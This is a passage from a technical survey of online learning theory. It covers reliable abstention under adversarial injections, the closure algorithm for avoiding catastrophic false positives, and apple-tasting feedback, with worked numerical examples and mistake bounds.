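Goel and colleagues instead measure how uncertain the remaining rules are about ordinary inputs. They define ρ_k(V) as the probability that the version space V shatters k random ordinary inputs, meaning that its rules can label them in every possible way. For example, ρ_1(V) is the chance that the remaining rules disagree about a new ordinary input. If the class has VC dimension d, then ρ_k is zero for every k above d, so the learner has only d probabilities to reduce. It starts with ρ_d and works down to ρ_1. On average, it makes at most d² · ln T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions. For d = 5 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 345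 mistakes and 30 wrongful abstentions.

### The weighted shattering potential

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues improved both numbers by combining all the levels into one quantity, the weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + β · ρ_1(V) + β² · ρ_2(V) + … + β^d · ρ_d(V)

Here ρ_0 is 1 as long as any rule remains, and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. The learner must know the distribution of ordinary inputs. On each round, it does the following:

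1. Split the remaining rules into those that label the current input 0 and those that label it 1, and compute the potential of each group.
2. If both potentials are above three quarters of Θ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise, predict the label of the group with the larger potential.
4. After a mistake, keep only the group that was right.

For cut-offs between 0 and 1, uniformly random ordinary inputs, and β = 100, the potential is 1 + 100w when the cut-off could lie anywhere in a gap of width w. With a gap of 0.2, the potential is 21. An input at the midpoint leaves a potential of 11 on either side, which is below three quarters of 21, so the learner guesses. With a gap of 0.005, the potential is 1.5. The midpoint leaves 1.25 on either side, which is above three quarters of 1.5, so the learner abstains.

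The learner therefore risks mistakes early, when each one provides a lot of information, and abstains more readily once ordinary inputs rarely fall in the gap. For cut-offs, this strategy is worse than the one that never errs, but it works for every class of finite VC dimension.

The mistake bound follows from how far the potential can fall. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and it never drops below 1 because the true rule always remains. After each mistake, only the group with the smaller potential remains, and its potential is at most three quarters of the previous total. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^d must be at least 1, so M is at most d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3). This limit holds in every run, even if the adversary adapts to the learner.

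We can bound the wrongful abstentions by considering any k ordinary inputs. If either group of rules shatters them, so does V. If both groups do, V also shatters these k inputs together with the current one. The two groups' potentials therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term for the larger sets that include the current input. The learner abstains only when the sum exceeds 1.5 · Θ(V), so whenever it abstains, the extra term exceeds half of Θ(V).

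If the current input is ordinary, it and the other k are k + 1 random ordinary inputs. The extra term is then, on average, ρ_1(V) + β · ρ_2(V) + … + β^(d−1) · ρ_d(V), which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/β.

The table shows both limits for d = 5 and a million rounds.

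| β | Most mistakes in any run | Limit on expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 320 | 0.02 |

Reducing the wrongful abstentions by a factor of ten adds only about 40 mistakes, but reducing the mistakes greatly raises the limit on wrongful abstentions. At β = 2, the learner may still make 19 mistakes, and the limit on wrongful abstentions equals the number of rounds. Lowering the mistake bound below one requires β under 0.06, which raises the abstention limit to more than 33 million in a run of one million rounds. The danger-interval example shows that a better proof would not solve this problem in the general case.

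For a fixed β, the mistake bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With d = 5 and β = 2,000, the learner makes at most 132 mistakes however long it runs, and on average it abstains on at most one in 1,000 ordinary inputs.

Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) point out that if the quantities in the 2023 algorithm are estimated by straightforward sampling, the number of samples needed grows like T raised to a multiple of d. Computing the weighted potential also typically takes time exponential in d.

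### Learning without knowing what is ordinary

A learner that doesn't know the distribution could try to estimate it from past inputs, but these include the injected ones. For example, the learner could estimate ρ_1 by leaving out each past input in turn and checking whether the others settle its label. An attacker can defeat this by repeating one input 1,000 times. The other copies settle each copy's label, so the estimate falls towards zero although the learner has learned nothing new.

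Edelman and Goel prove that some loss is unavoidable. In their construction, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule labels the nodes on one path from the root as "danger" and all others as "safe". This class of rules has a VC dimension of only 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random draws from the 100 children of one node on the true path, and exactly one of these children continues the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary has injected the other 99. The learner cannot tell from what it sees which block is the ordinary one.

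If the learner always abstains, it makes 100 wrongful abstentions. If it calls every unfamiliar node safe, it makes a mistake when the dangerous child first appears in a block, which happens in about 63 of the 100 blocks. No mixture of the two strategies does fundamentally better. In general, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least in proportion to √T. A learner that knew the distribution could recognise the 99 injected blocks, abstain on them without penalty, and make at most one mistake in the ordinary block.

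Goel and colleagues had already achieved √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, for classes of VC dimension 1, which nearly settled the question for those classes. They had a similar result for boxes, which are rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of several measurements. Edelman and Goel then achieved combined errors of about T^(2/3) for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. Their learner predicts only when small sets of past examples guarantee that, whatever the adversary has injected, a mistake would reduce its remaining uncertainty.

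The result for the plane depends on abstention. Without it, an attacker can use correctly labelled examples to make a learner misclassify a chosen input, even for straight-line rules in the plane. In the injection model, the attacker can still use many inputs to attack a single target, but this adds only one error to the learner's total.

Also in February 2026, Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension. They run a separate learner for each possible small set of past rounds, and each learner treats its set as the ordinary inputs. At least one of these sets is correct, and a voting scheme that combines the learners does nearly as well as the best one. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the combined learner makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, ignoring logarithmic factors, d² · T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. At α = 1/4, both grow like T^(3/4). The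 method needs exponentially many learners, so it mainly shows that learning is possible.

Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for adversaries that fix their injections in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, their learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. Choosing α to make these equal gives on the order of √(dT) of each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 for d = 1 and a million rounds, compared with about 32,000 for T^(3/4).

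The new learner keeps the three-quarters rule but replaces the probabilities with a weighted count. It counts the sets of past inputs that could again take every possible labelling if the learner forgot their labels and kept all the others. The learner doesn't estimate the distribution, so the adversary has no estimate to corrupt. In the simplest version, each new input raises the weighted count by a factor of at most 1 + β and each mistake lowers it by at least a quarter, so for small β the learner makes at most about 3.5 · βT mistakes.

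The limit on wrongful abstentions again comes from the random order of the ordinary inputs. For small β, at most about 2d/β of the inputs seen so far would make the learner abstain if they came last. Each of the first i ordinary inputs is equally likely to come last, so the chance of abstaining on the i-th is at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over the rounds gives d/β times a logarithm. Blanchard and colleagues remove the logarithm by giving older inputs more weight.

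The guarantee is much weaker when the learner doesn't know the distribution. With d = 5, a million rounds and balanced errors, the proved limit is about 15,300 mistakes, compared with 240 when the learner knows the distribution. Wrongful abstentions are on the order of thousands instead of two.

### What a bounded number of mistakes costs

Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for each VC dimension, some class allows no better trade-off, apart from constant factors. If the number of mistakes on such a class must stay bounded as T grows, the number of wrongful abstentions on ordinary inputs must grow in proportion to T.

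Yu and Blanchard give a version with explicit numbers for a class of VC dimension 1. For any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces some adversary that forces either T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions on average. Setting α = 0 shows that a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes can be forced to abstain wrongly on at least half of all rounds on average. A learner allowed ten mistakes on average can still be forced to abstain wrongly about once every 640 rounds, however long it runs.

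The tradeoff between mistakes and wrongful abstentions is also much worse when the learner doesn't know the distribution. A learner that knows it can halve its limit on wrongful abstentions by allowing about 12 more mistakes when d = 5. Without that knowledge, halving wrongful abstentions can double the number of mistakes. These results are for the hardest classes. Cut-offs also have VC dimension 1, but a learner can handle them with no mistakes and a few dozen wrongful abstentions.

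### Hidden labels and adaptive adversaries

Censored feedback, where the learner sees no label after abstaining, makes no difference when the learner knows the distribution. The potential-based algorithm discards rules only after a mistake, and every prediction reveals its label. (Feedback is scarcer when only risky actions reveal anything.)

When the distribution is unknown, censoring can also invalidate the argument from random order. If the learner stores only the inputs whose labels it has seen, its own decisions determine which inputs are stored. Blanchard and colleagues solve this by storing every input without its label and using labels only after mistakes. The learner also restores the full class of rules at regular intervals, which limits how much its past mistakes can shape the current version space. Together, these changes preserve the trade-off up to constant factors, apart from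 at most on the order of d · (ln T)³ extra wrongful abstentions.

An adaptive adversary, which chooses each injection after watching the learner, is harder to handle because the random-order argument relies on reordering the ordinary inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed. Against this adversary, reordering the ordinary inputs would also change the injections.

Yu and Blanchard avoid this problem for classes with a finite reduction dimension. Fixing the labels of a limited number of inputs narrows the class, and different choices narrow it in different ways. The reduction dimension is finite if the number of narrowed classes that can be distinguished using n test inputs grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Linear classifiers, which separate inputs with a flat boundary, meet this condition.

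For such classes, Blanchard and colleagues recover nearly the same trade-off, even with censored feedback, but with large additional factors. For linear classifiers with p features, the mistake bound includes a term of order p⁵ · (ln T)⁵. Even with one feature and ignoring constants, that term is about 500,000 for a million rounds, so the guarantee becomes informative only in much longer runs. Nobody has yet shown whether a learner can achieve sublinear errors against adaptive adversaries for every class of finite VC dimension.

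### When no rule is perfect

All these guarantees assume that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, allowed labels to be wrong, but Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, describes the earlier results as limited to cut-off rules with random label errors. Montasser lets the adversary choose any labels.

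In this agnostic version, abstention is reliable if two quantities both grow more slowly than T:

- excess mistakes, meaning the learner's regret relative to the best single rule in the class
- wrongful abstentions, which are still abstentions on ordinary inputs only.

The method uses pairs of rules called brackets. Suppose the best cut-off for predicting rain is 1,003 hectopascals. A bracket with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1,005 predicts rain at or below 1,000 and a dry day above 1,005, and abstains in between. Whenever it predicts, it agrees with the best cut-off, so it never makes a mistake that the best cut-off avoids.

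The learner divides the run into blocks. At the start of each block, it builds a set of brackets that covers every rule in the class, each narrow enough that it would not have abstained on any input seen so far. These inputs include the past ordinary ones, so each bracket will rarely abstain on new ordinary inputs, provided the rules that form the brackets have a finite VC dimension. Injected inputs only make the brackets narrower, so the learner doesn't need to know which inputs were ordinary. During the block, it picks a bracket at random on each round and lowers the weight of those that err.

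Montasser proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, the expected excess mistakes are at most on the order of √(T^(1+α) · ln N), where N is the number of brackets needed. Expected wrongful abstentions are on the order of T^(1−α), plus a term that grows with (ln T)². At α = 1/3, both grow like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring the other factors. The bound on excess mistakes is much smaller when the best rule makes few mistakes. If it makes 300, the bound falls from 10,000 to about 270, again ignoring the factors that depend on N. If it makes none, excess mistakes and wrongful abstentions can both be close to √T.

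These results hold against adaptive adversaries. Like other regret bounds, however, they don't limit the mistakes that the best rule itself makes.

Under censored feedback, Montasser compares the learner with the best rule only on the rounds where the learner predicted. Suppose the best rule makes 300 mistakes, 250 of them on rounds where the learner abstained. The learner's mistakes are then compared with at most 50. If all 300 counted, the learner could abstain on the hardest inputs and still have the best rule's mistakes there offset its own mistakes elsewhere. The bounds stay almost the same under this stricter comparison.

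The bracket method works for linear classifiers and for neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It doesn't work for every class of finite VC dimension, because some classes of VC dimension 2 need arbitrarily many brackets. For linear classifiers with d features, the running time grows like the length of the history raised to a multiple of d. This is much faster than running a separate learner for every guess about which inputs were ordinary, but still impractical when d is large.

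## When only one kind of error is catastrophic

Often only one of the two possible errors is catastrophic. Driving a lorry onto a bridge that can't hold it may kill people, while turning back from a sound bridge only means a detour. In this section, a catastrophe is a false positive, which means treating an unsafe input as safe. A false negative, which means refusing a safe input, is only an inconvenience. A learner that must avoid both kinds of error may have to abstain exponentially often, but for some classes of rules, a learner that must avoid only false positives can do so while refusing few safe inputs.

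### The closure algorithm

Each rule defines a region containing the inputs it labels safe. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any of its regions is also a region in the class. Boxes have this property because the overlap of two boxes is either a box or empty. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists other examples, such as regions bounded by several flat surfaces.

Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, describe the standard method for such classes, the closure algorithm:

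1. Start with the smallest region in the class, which is often empty.
2. Call an input safe only if it lies in the current region, and refuse it otherwise.
3. If a refused input turns out to be safe, expand the region to the smallest one in the class that contains every input known to be safe.

Suppose a boiler is safe when its temperature and pressure both stay within unknown limits. It has run safely at 60 degrees and 2 bar, and at 80 degrees and 3 bar. The smallest box around these points covers 60 to 80 degrees and 2 to 3 bar. The learner therefore approves 70 degrees at 2.5 bar but refuses 85 degrees at the same pressure. If 85 degrees turns out to be safe, the box expands to include it.

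The learner approves only inputs in its current region, which is the overlap of all the regions that contain every known safe input. The true region is one of these, so the current region lies inside it, and the learner never makes a false positive.

Each false negative makes the region strictly larger, so the successive regions form a chain, each nested inside the next. The number of false negatives is therefore at most the number of steps in the longest chain in the class. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit as the threshold dimension.

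No learner that rules out false positives can guarantee fewer refusals. An adversary can move up the longest chain, each time presenting an input that lies in the next region but outside the current one. The current region might be the true one, so the learner has to refuse. The adversary then reveals that the input was safe.

### What caution costs on switches and intervals

The machine that is safe to start only with certain switches in certain positions has an intersection-closed class. With n switches, a learner could master it with at most n + 1 harmless refusals. Suppose it has four switches, and the first setting that proves safe is on-off-on-on. The region then contains only that setting. If on-off-off-on also proves safe, the third switch doesn't matter, and the region grows to two settings. At its slowest, the region grows from 0 settings to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which takes five errors.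 With 40 switches, the longest chain has only 41 steps, although the class contains more than 10^19 rules.

Intervals have far fewer rules but much longer chains. Suppose a gauge has 1,000 marks and the safe readings form one unbroken interval. If every reading is safe and the adversary presents them in order, the region known to be safe grows one mark at a time, and the learner refuses all 1,000.

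Halving would make at most 18 mistakes on this class of 500,501 rules, but some of those mistakes could be catastrophes. If the first reading is 500, it is safe under 250,500 rules and unsafe under 250,001, so Halving would approve it without any evidence that it is safe.

The closure algorithm does much better when the inputs are random. It refuses a safe reading only if that reading is lower or higher than every safe reading so far. Helmbold and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the chance of an error on round t is at most d/t. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so the expected number of false negatives over a million rounds is at most about 29, even on a gauge with infinitely many possible readings.

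A designer may know only that the safe region is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two safe points is also safe. The closure algorithm then approves the convex hull of the known safe points, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band around them would enclose. Dmitriev and colleagues analyse the case where all inputs are drawn at random from inside the safe region and don't concentrate too heavily anywhere. With p ≥ 2 measurements per input, expected false negatives grow like T^((p−1)/(p+1)). Ignoring constants, that is 100 in a million rounds for two measurements, 1,000 for three and about 81,000 for ten.

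### Why the direction of the error matters

Suppose exactly one of a million valves is safe to open. The learner refuses every valve until it finds out that one it refused was safe, so it makes one harmless error. If instead exactly one valve is unsafe, then, as with the special string, the learner may have to refuse 999,999 safe valves before it knows which one is dangerous.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues point out in *Apple Tasting* (2023) that both kinds of class have a Littlestone dimension of 1. A bound on the total number of mistakes therefore does not distinguish between them.

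The earlier examples of warning signs and reactor pumps show the same contrast. In the first, an input is dangerous when at least one relevant warning sign is present, so it is safe when all the relevant signs are absent. These safe regions are intersection-closed. Each false negative shows that at least one more sign is irrelevant, so with 20 signs the learner makes at most 20 false negatives.

Learning safely is much harder when the reactor needs only one relevant pump running to be safe. An adversary can present every combination of running pumps from the largest to the smallest, leaving out only "all on" and "all off". Each time, the relevant pumps might be exactly the ones that are off, so the learner has to refuse. If all the pumps are relevant, every refusal is unnecessary, and with 20 pumps there are 1,048,574 of them.

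The unsafe regions in the pump example are intersection-closed, so a designer could run the closure algorithm on those instead. The learner would then make at most 19 errors, but all of them would be accidents.

### Which classes allow zero catastrophes

Even if its class isn't intersection-closed, a learner can avoid false positives by approving an input only when every rule in its version space classifies that input as safe. Unsafe examples can now help by eliminating rules. For example, if exactly one valve is dangerous, a learner that finds it knows that all the others are safe to open.

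The number of false negatives depends on how long an adversary can keep the learner uncertain. Suppose some rule labels every input on a list safe and, for each input, another rule labels it unsafe but all the earlier ones safe. The adversary can present the inputs in order and reveal each to be safe, and the learner has to refuse every one.

Raman and colleagues prove a result that, with the two labels swapped, implies that the length of the longest such list is also an upper limit. A class therefore allows zero false positives with a bounded number of false negatives exactly when these lists have a maximum length. Every finite class meets this condition, because a class of N rules allows lists of at most N − 1 inputs.

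The bridge with an unknown weight limit doesn't qualify, although the number of refusals is finite in every game. If the limit is 50 tonnes, for example, the closure algorithm refuses at most 50 safe loads.

The same result covers learners that may cause a few catastrophes. *On-Line Learning with Linear Loss Constraints* (Littlestone and Long, 1993) had already described an optimal algorithm for learners with constraints on both kinds of mistake. Raman and colleagues calculate the two limits from mistake trees in which one label can appear only a fixed number of times on each path. The figures below assume the bridge's limit is known to be between 0 and 1,000 tonnes.

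| Catastrophes allowed | Most safe loads refused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |

The saving from a single collapse is large, for the same reason that a second egg saves so many drops.

### Reliable learning from imperfect data

The closure algorithm assumes that some rule in the class is always right. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, drop this assumption for inputs drawn at random. The same input may even be safe on one occasion and unsafe on another. With high probability, a positive-reliable learner must produce a classifier that meets two conditions:

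- Its rate of false positives is at most ε.
- Its rate of false negatives is within ε of the lowest rate achieved by any rule in the class that makes no false positives.

They show how to build such a learner from any agnostic learner, which tries only to make as few errors as the best rule. They relabel each safe training example as "unsafe" with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leave the unsafe examples unchanged.

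Suppose ε = 0.02 and the data contain 1,000 similar safe inputs. On average, the relabelling changes 495 of them to "unsafe" and leaves 505 unchanged. Approving the whole group produces 495 apparent errors and refusing it produces 505, so approval is only slightly better. If the group also contains 11 inputs that really are unsafe, approval produces 506 apparent errors while refusal still produces 505, so the learner does better to refuse. The relabelling therefore makes one false positive count as much as 100 false negatives.

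*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) mentions simpler ways to get a similar effect, such as giving unsafe examples more weight or approving only the inputs a classifier is most confident about.

This guarantee limits only the rate of catastrophes, so keeping the expected number in a million rounds down to 0.01 would require ε = 10^−8, and the underlying agnostic learner would have to come within 5 × 10^−17 of the best possible error rate. If accidents occasionally happen everywhere, the only rule with no false positives may be to refuse everything, in which case a learner that always refuses trivially meets the second condition.

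Kalai and colleagues extend the method to safe regions made up of several pieces. Each pass trains a classifier on the inputs that all earlier passes refused, and the final classifier approves an input if any pass approved it. For five pieces and ε = 0.02, this takes about 23 passes. Each pass must have a very low false-positive rate, because the final classifier repeats every false positive from every pass. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) studies more generally how to combine weak learners with one-sided guarantees. One of its examples is a learner that may be wrong more than half the time but has a false-positive rate of at most 0.001.

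If both kinds of error are serious, a fully reliable learner can combine two classifiers, one that rarely approves unsafe inputs and one that rarely refuses safe ones. It predicts when they agree and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the learner's error rate is at most ε and that it is right nearly as often as the best error-free combination of this kind.

Accepting a low rate of false positives instead of none can also make more classes learnable. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) studies learners that see only safe examples and must choose a region from the class being learned. In one case, inputs 1 and 2 are known to be safe, but the class has no region containing just those two. The learner therefore adds a third input, chosen at random from a large set. If that set has a million members, any particular unsafe input has at most a one-in-a-million chance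 of being added. This example refuted Natarajan's conjecture that such learning requires an intersection-closed class. For safety, however, restricting the learner to the class doesn't help, because a learner free to approve just inputs 1 and 2 would take no risk.

### What the guarantee of zero rests on

The closure algorithm can cause repeated catastrophes if the true safe region isn't in the class. Suppose the boiler is safe from 60 to 90 degrees except between 74 and 76, where it vibrates dangerously. After safe runs at 70 and 80 degrees, the learner approves 75, which causes an accident. The algorithm changes its region only by expanding it after false negatives, so it approves 75 degrees again.

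Helmbold and colleagues give algorithms that learn such a hole by treating it as a second region to subtract from the first. With p nested regions, the total number of mistakes is at most p times the closure algorithm's limit. But the learner expands the hole only after approving an input inside it, and each such approval is an accident.

A single unsafe input mislabelled as safe can also enlarge the region permanently. *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm* (Auer and Cesa-Bianchi, 1994) modifies the algorithm to tolerate wrong labels. If the original makes at most m mistakes, the modified version makes at most m + (d + 1)K with K wrong labels, where d measures the complexity of the class. With d = 2, five wrong labels add at most 15 mistakes. The total is still finite, but the mistakes are no longer all guaranteed to be harmless.

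The closure algorithm is much more robust than halving to labels that come from the learner's own earlier predictions, as can happen when developers train a model on the output of older versions. Dmitriev and colleagues study an adversary that may replace the true label with one of these predictions. Such labels can mislead halving. The closure algorithm has only ever approved safe inputs, so a repeated "safe" is always true, and it ignores a repeated "unsafe". For cut-offs on N points, the adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to N, so the closure algorithm makes at most a constant factor more mistakes than the best possible learner.

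All the guarantees of zero catastrophes with few refusals require the learner to see the true label even after it refuses. Someone has to find out whether the lorry could have crossed the bridge or whether the boiler would have run safely at 85 degrees. If refusals hide the label, the closure algorithm's region never grows, and a learner that starts with an empty region refuses every input.

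## Learning when only risky actions give feedback

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner that can find out whether an input is safe only by acting on it. Apples arrive one at a time, and some are rotten. The learner either tastes each apple and finds out whether it was good, or discards it and learns nothing. Tasting a rotten apple is a false positive, and discarding a good one is a false negative.

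Raman and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. If a court keeps someone in prison because of such a prediction, nobody finds out whether that person would have reoffended, so the court can discover that it was too lenient but not that it was too strict.

### Why a learner that takes no risks learns nothing

The closure algorithm can't expand its region here because it does so only after learning that a refused input was safe. If the boiler's operator asks 1,000 times to run it at 85 degrees, which is safe but outside the known region, the algorithm refuses all 1,000 times instead of once. Its false negatives can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

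Every learner that rules out false positives has this problem. It can taste an input only when all the remaining rules label it safe, so tasting never gives the learner new information.

Allowing a small chance of catastrophe barely reduces the number of safe inputs the learner refuses. Suppose two rules disagree about one input, and the adversary presents that input on each of a million rounds. Let q be the probability that the learner ever accepts it. If the input is unsafe, the chance of a catastrophe is q. If it is safe, the learner refuses it every time with probability 1 − q. If the learner keeps the chance of a catastrophe to 1%, the adversary can therefore make it refuse at least 990,000 safe inputs on average. Raman and colleagues count both kinds of error together and do not state this limit, but it follows directly from the model. With full feedback, the learner would find out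 whether the input is safe after refusing it once.

### Tasting at random

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long found a way to convert a full-feedback learner into an apple taster. Suppose that with full feedback the original learner makes at most a false positives and b false negatives. As Raman and colleagues describe it, the converted learner does the following on each round:

1. If the original learner would taste the input, taste it.
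2. If the original learner would refuse it, taste it anyway with probability p.
3. After a tasting, pass the label to the original learner. After a refusal, leave the original learner unchanged.

The original learner's decisions to taste cause at most *a* false positives, and the random tastings add at most *pT* on average. When the original learner would refuse a safe input, a random tasting exposes the error with probability *p*, so the converted learner makes about 1/*p* − 1 false negatives for each error it exposes. The converted learner can expose at most *b* errors, so it makes at most *b*(1/*p* − 1) false negatives on average.

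A higher p means more false positives and fewer false negatives. The sum pT + b/p is smallest at p = √(b/T), where both terms equal √(bT). The expected number of mistakes is then at most a + 2√(bT), of which at most a + √(bT) are false positives.

For the machine with 40 switches, the closure algorithm makes no false positives and at most 41 false negatives with full feedback. Over a million rounds, the converted learner randomly accepts 0.64% of the inputs that the algorithm would refuse. This can cause about 6,400 false positives and nearly as many false negatives. Over 100 million rounds, it accepts only 0.064% of such inputs, but the limit on false positives rises to about 64,000.

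Nearly all the random tastings can be catastrophes. If the closure algorithm would refuse on every round, the learner makes about 6,400 random tastings. At most 41 of them can be safe, because each safe one exposes an error by the algorithm, and the rest are false positives. This follows from Raman and colleagues' proof, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves.

The same proof covers other values of p. With p = 0.0001, the learner makes at most 100 false positives on average in a million rounds, but the limit on false negatives rises to about 410,000. Reducing the expected number of false positives to 0.01 would require p = 10^−8. The limit on false negatives would then be far above the million rounds played, so it would guarantee nothing.

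The choice of the original learner matters too. For the bridge whose limit is between 0 and 1,000 tonnes, a designer can choose among several full-feedback learners. The table shows the results of applying random tasting to each over a million rounds.

| False positives with full feedback | False negatives with full feedback | False positives with random tasting | False negatives with random tasting |
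|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 30,623 |
| 1 | 44 | 6,634 | 6,589 |
| 2 | 18 | 4,245 | 4,225 |
| 44 | 1 | 1,044 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The learner that is safest with full feedback has the worst limit here, because it relies most on labels it no longer sees. The learner in the last row sends every lorry across unless it knows the bridge can't hold the load. It never refuses a safe load, so it doesn't need random tasting.

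Random tasting is much easier to justify when tasting only costs money. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses a version of it for a classifier that predicts whether a cheap heuristic disagrees with an expert. A prediction of "disagree" counts as a tasting, since only then does the classifier find out whether it was right. An unnecessary tasting wastes a query, while a wrong "agree" puts an error into the training data, so the paper sometimes uses random tastings more often than the original method does.

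The learner can also choose its tastings without randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a deterministic learner that makes at most on the order of √(L · T · ln T) mistakes over T rounds, where L is the Littlestone dimension, and proves that this is the best possible bound for some classes. The bound is larger than the random method's by a factor of √(ln T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds, but it holds in every run instead of on average.

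### Effective width and the three growth rates

Some classes avoid the square-root growth in mistakes. Raman and colleagues identify them using mistake trees in which each path ends once it contains w "safe" labels. The effective width W is the smallest w for which the depth of these trees is bounded. Equivalently, W − 1 is the number of false negatives that a deterministic full-feedback learner must risk to keep its false positives bounded.

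If D is the maximum depth at that width, the expected number of mistakes with apple-tasting feedback is at most D + 2√((W − 1)T). For long enough runs, no learner can guarantee fewer than √((W − 1)T)/8. As T grows, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes therefore stays constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T.

The number of mistakes stays constant when W = 1, as with a set of valves of which exactly one is unsafe. The learner opens every valve that might be safe, makes one mistake and then knows which valve to avoid. For any finite class of N rules, the same strategy makes at most N − 1 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least one rule. These mistakes are all false positives, so the learner achieves the best of the three rates by taking every action that might be safe.

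The √T rate applies when W is finite but at least 2, for instance when exactly one of infinitely many valves is safe. With full feedback, the learner could solve this problem with one harmless refusal. With apple-tasting feedback, Raman and colleagues have the learner count its refusals of each valve and open a valve once its count reaches r. At most T/r valves can reach that count, so the learner makes at most T/r false positives. It makes at most r false negatives, because it opens the safe valve after r refusals. In a million rounds, r = 1,000 allows up to 1,000 errors of each kind, and r = 100,000 allows up to 10 false positives and 100,000 false negatives.

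Some such trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a learner may cause at most 10 false positives on average in a million rounds. The adversary presents 20 valves in turn, each 50,000 times. If all of them are unsafe, the learner's chances of ever opening each valve add up to at most 10, so for at least one valve that chance is at most 1/2. If that valve is instead the only safe one, the learner still has at least a 1/2 chance of refusing it all 50,000 times, which means at least 25,000 false negatives on average.

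Raman and colleagues use repeated inputs like these to bound total mistakes. They don't apply the argument to false positives alone, but doing so shows that, for every class with W ≥ 2, a learner whose expected false positives are at most F, with F ≥ 1/2, has worst-case expected false negatives at least on the order of T/F. So if the number of catastrophes must stay bounded as T grows, needless refusals must grow in proportion to T.

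When W is infinite, total mistakes grow in proportion to T. This happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for cut-offs on an interval. The adversary can then force at least T/8 mistakes on average, but the learner still influences which kind they are, and it makes no false positives if it refuses everything. Whether total mistakes grow linearly or stay constant therefore doesn't determine whether the learner avoids catastrophes.

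### When no rule is perfect

Raman and colleagues also settled the case that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had left open, where no rule in the class is always right. They prove that the best possible regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(L · T · ln T). Regret in this setting must grow like √T even with full feedback, so hiding the labels after refusals multiplies the growth rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

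The algorithm weights a set of experts by past performance and tastes with a probability that depends on the weight of those in favour. It gets labels only when it tastes, so it divides each observed loss by the probability of tasting on that round. A mistake observed on a round with a 10% chance of tasting therefore counts ten times, which makes up on average for similar mistakes on rounds when it didn't taste. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 788, compared with 186 for full feedback.

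To keep these estimates reliable, the algorithm tastes with probability at least 1.9% on every round, even if every expert advises against it. If all 10,000 inputs are unsafe and every expert predicts this correctly, the expected number of false positives is still about 186. The regret bound allows this because it gives a catastrophe the same weight as any other mistake.

### Letting the learner choose the order

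In the standard model, an adversary decides which apple comes next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) instead shows the learner all n inputs at the start and lets it choose the order. The learner still has to taste or refuse each one, and sees a label only after tasting. The paper compares this to a company that reads all its job applications and then decides whom to interview.

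The number of mistakes at the bridge depends heavily on the order of the lorries. Suppose a million lorries of known weights must cross, and the bridge's limit can be any number of tonnes. If the learner sends them from lightest to heaviest and turns back the rest once the bridge fails, it makes at most one mistake. An adversary who chose the order could force a number of mistakes proportional to the number of lorries. But the learner's one mistake is a collapse, so the strategy makes sense only if someone can rebuild the bridge or learn its limit from a harmless failure.

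Which rate applies to a class depends on its VC dimension, self-directed dimension and star number. The self-directed dimension is the number of mistakes that a learner must make with full feedback when it chooses the order of the inputs. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs such that one rule labels them all unsafe and, for each input, some other rule labels only that one of them safe. The star number is 1 for the bridge, because a bridge that holds 20 tonnes also holds 10. It is infinite when exactly one of infinitely many valves is safe.

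If the star number and the self-directed dimension are both finite, the number of mistakes is bounded by a constant. If only the star number is finite, the number grows without bound, but no faster than the logarithm of n. If the star number is infinite and the VC dimension is finite, it grows like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. If the VC dimension is infinite, it grows in proportion to n.

| Class | Adversary chooses the order | Learner chooses the order | Limit on false positives for a million inputs in the learner's order |
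|---|---|---|---|
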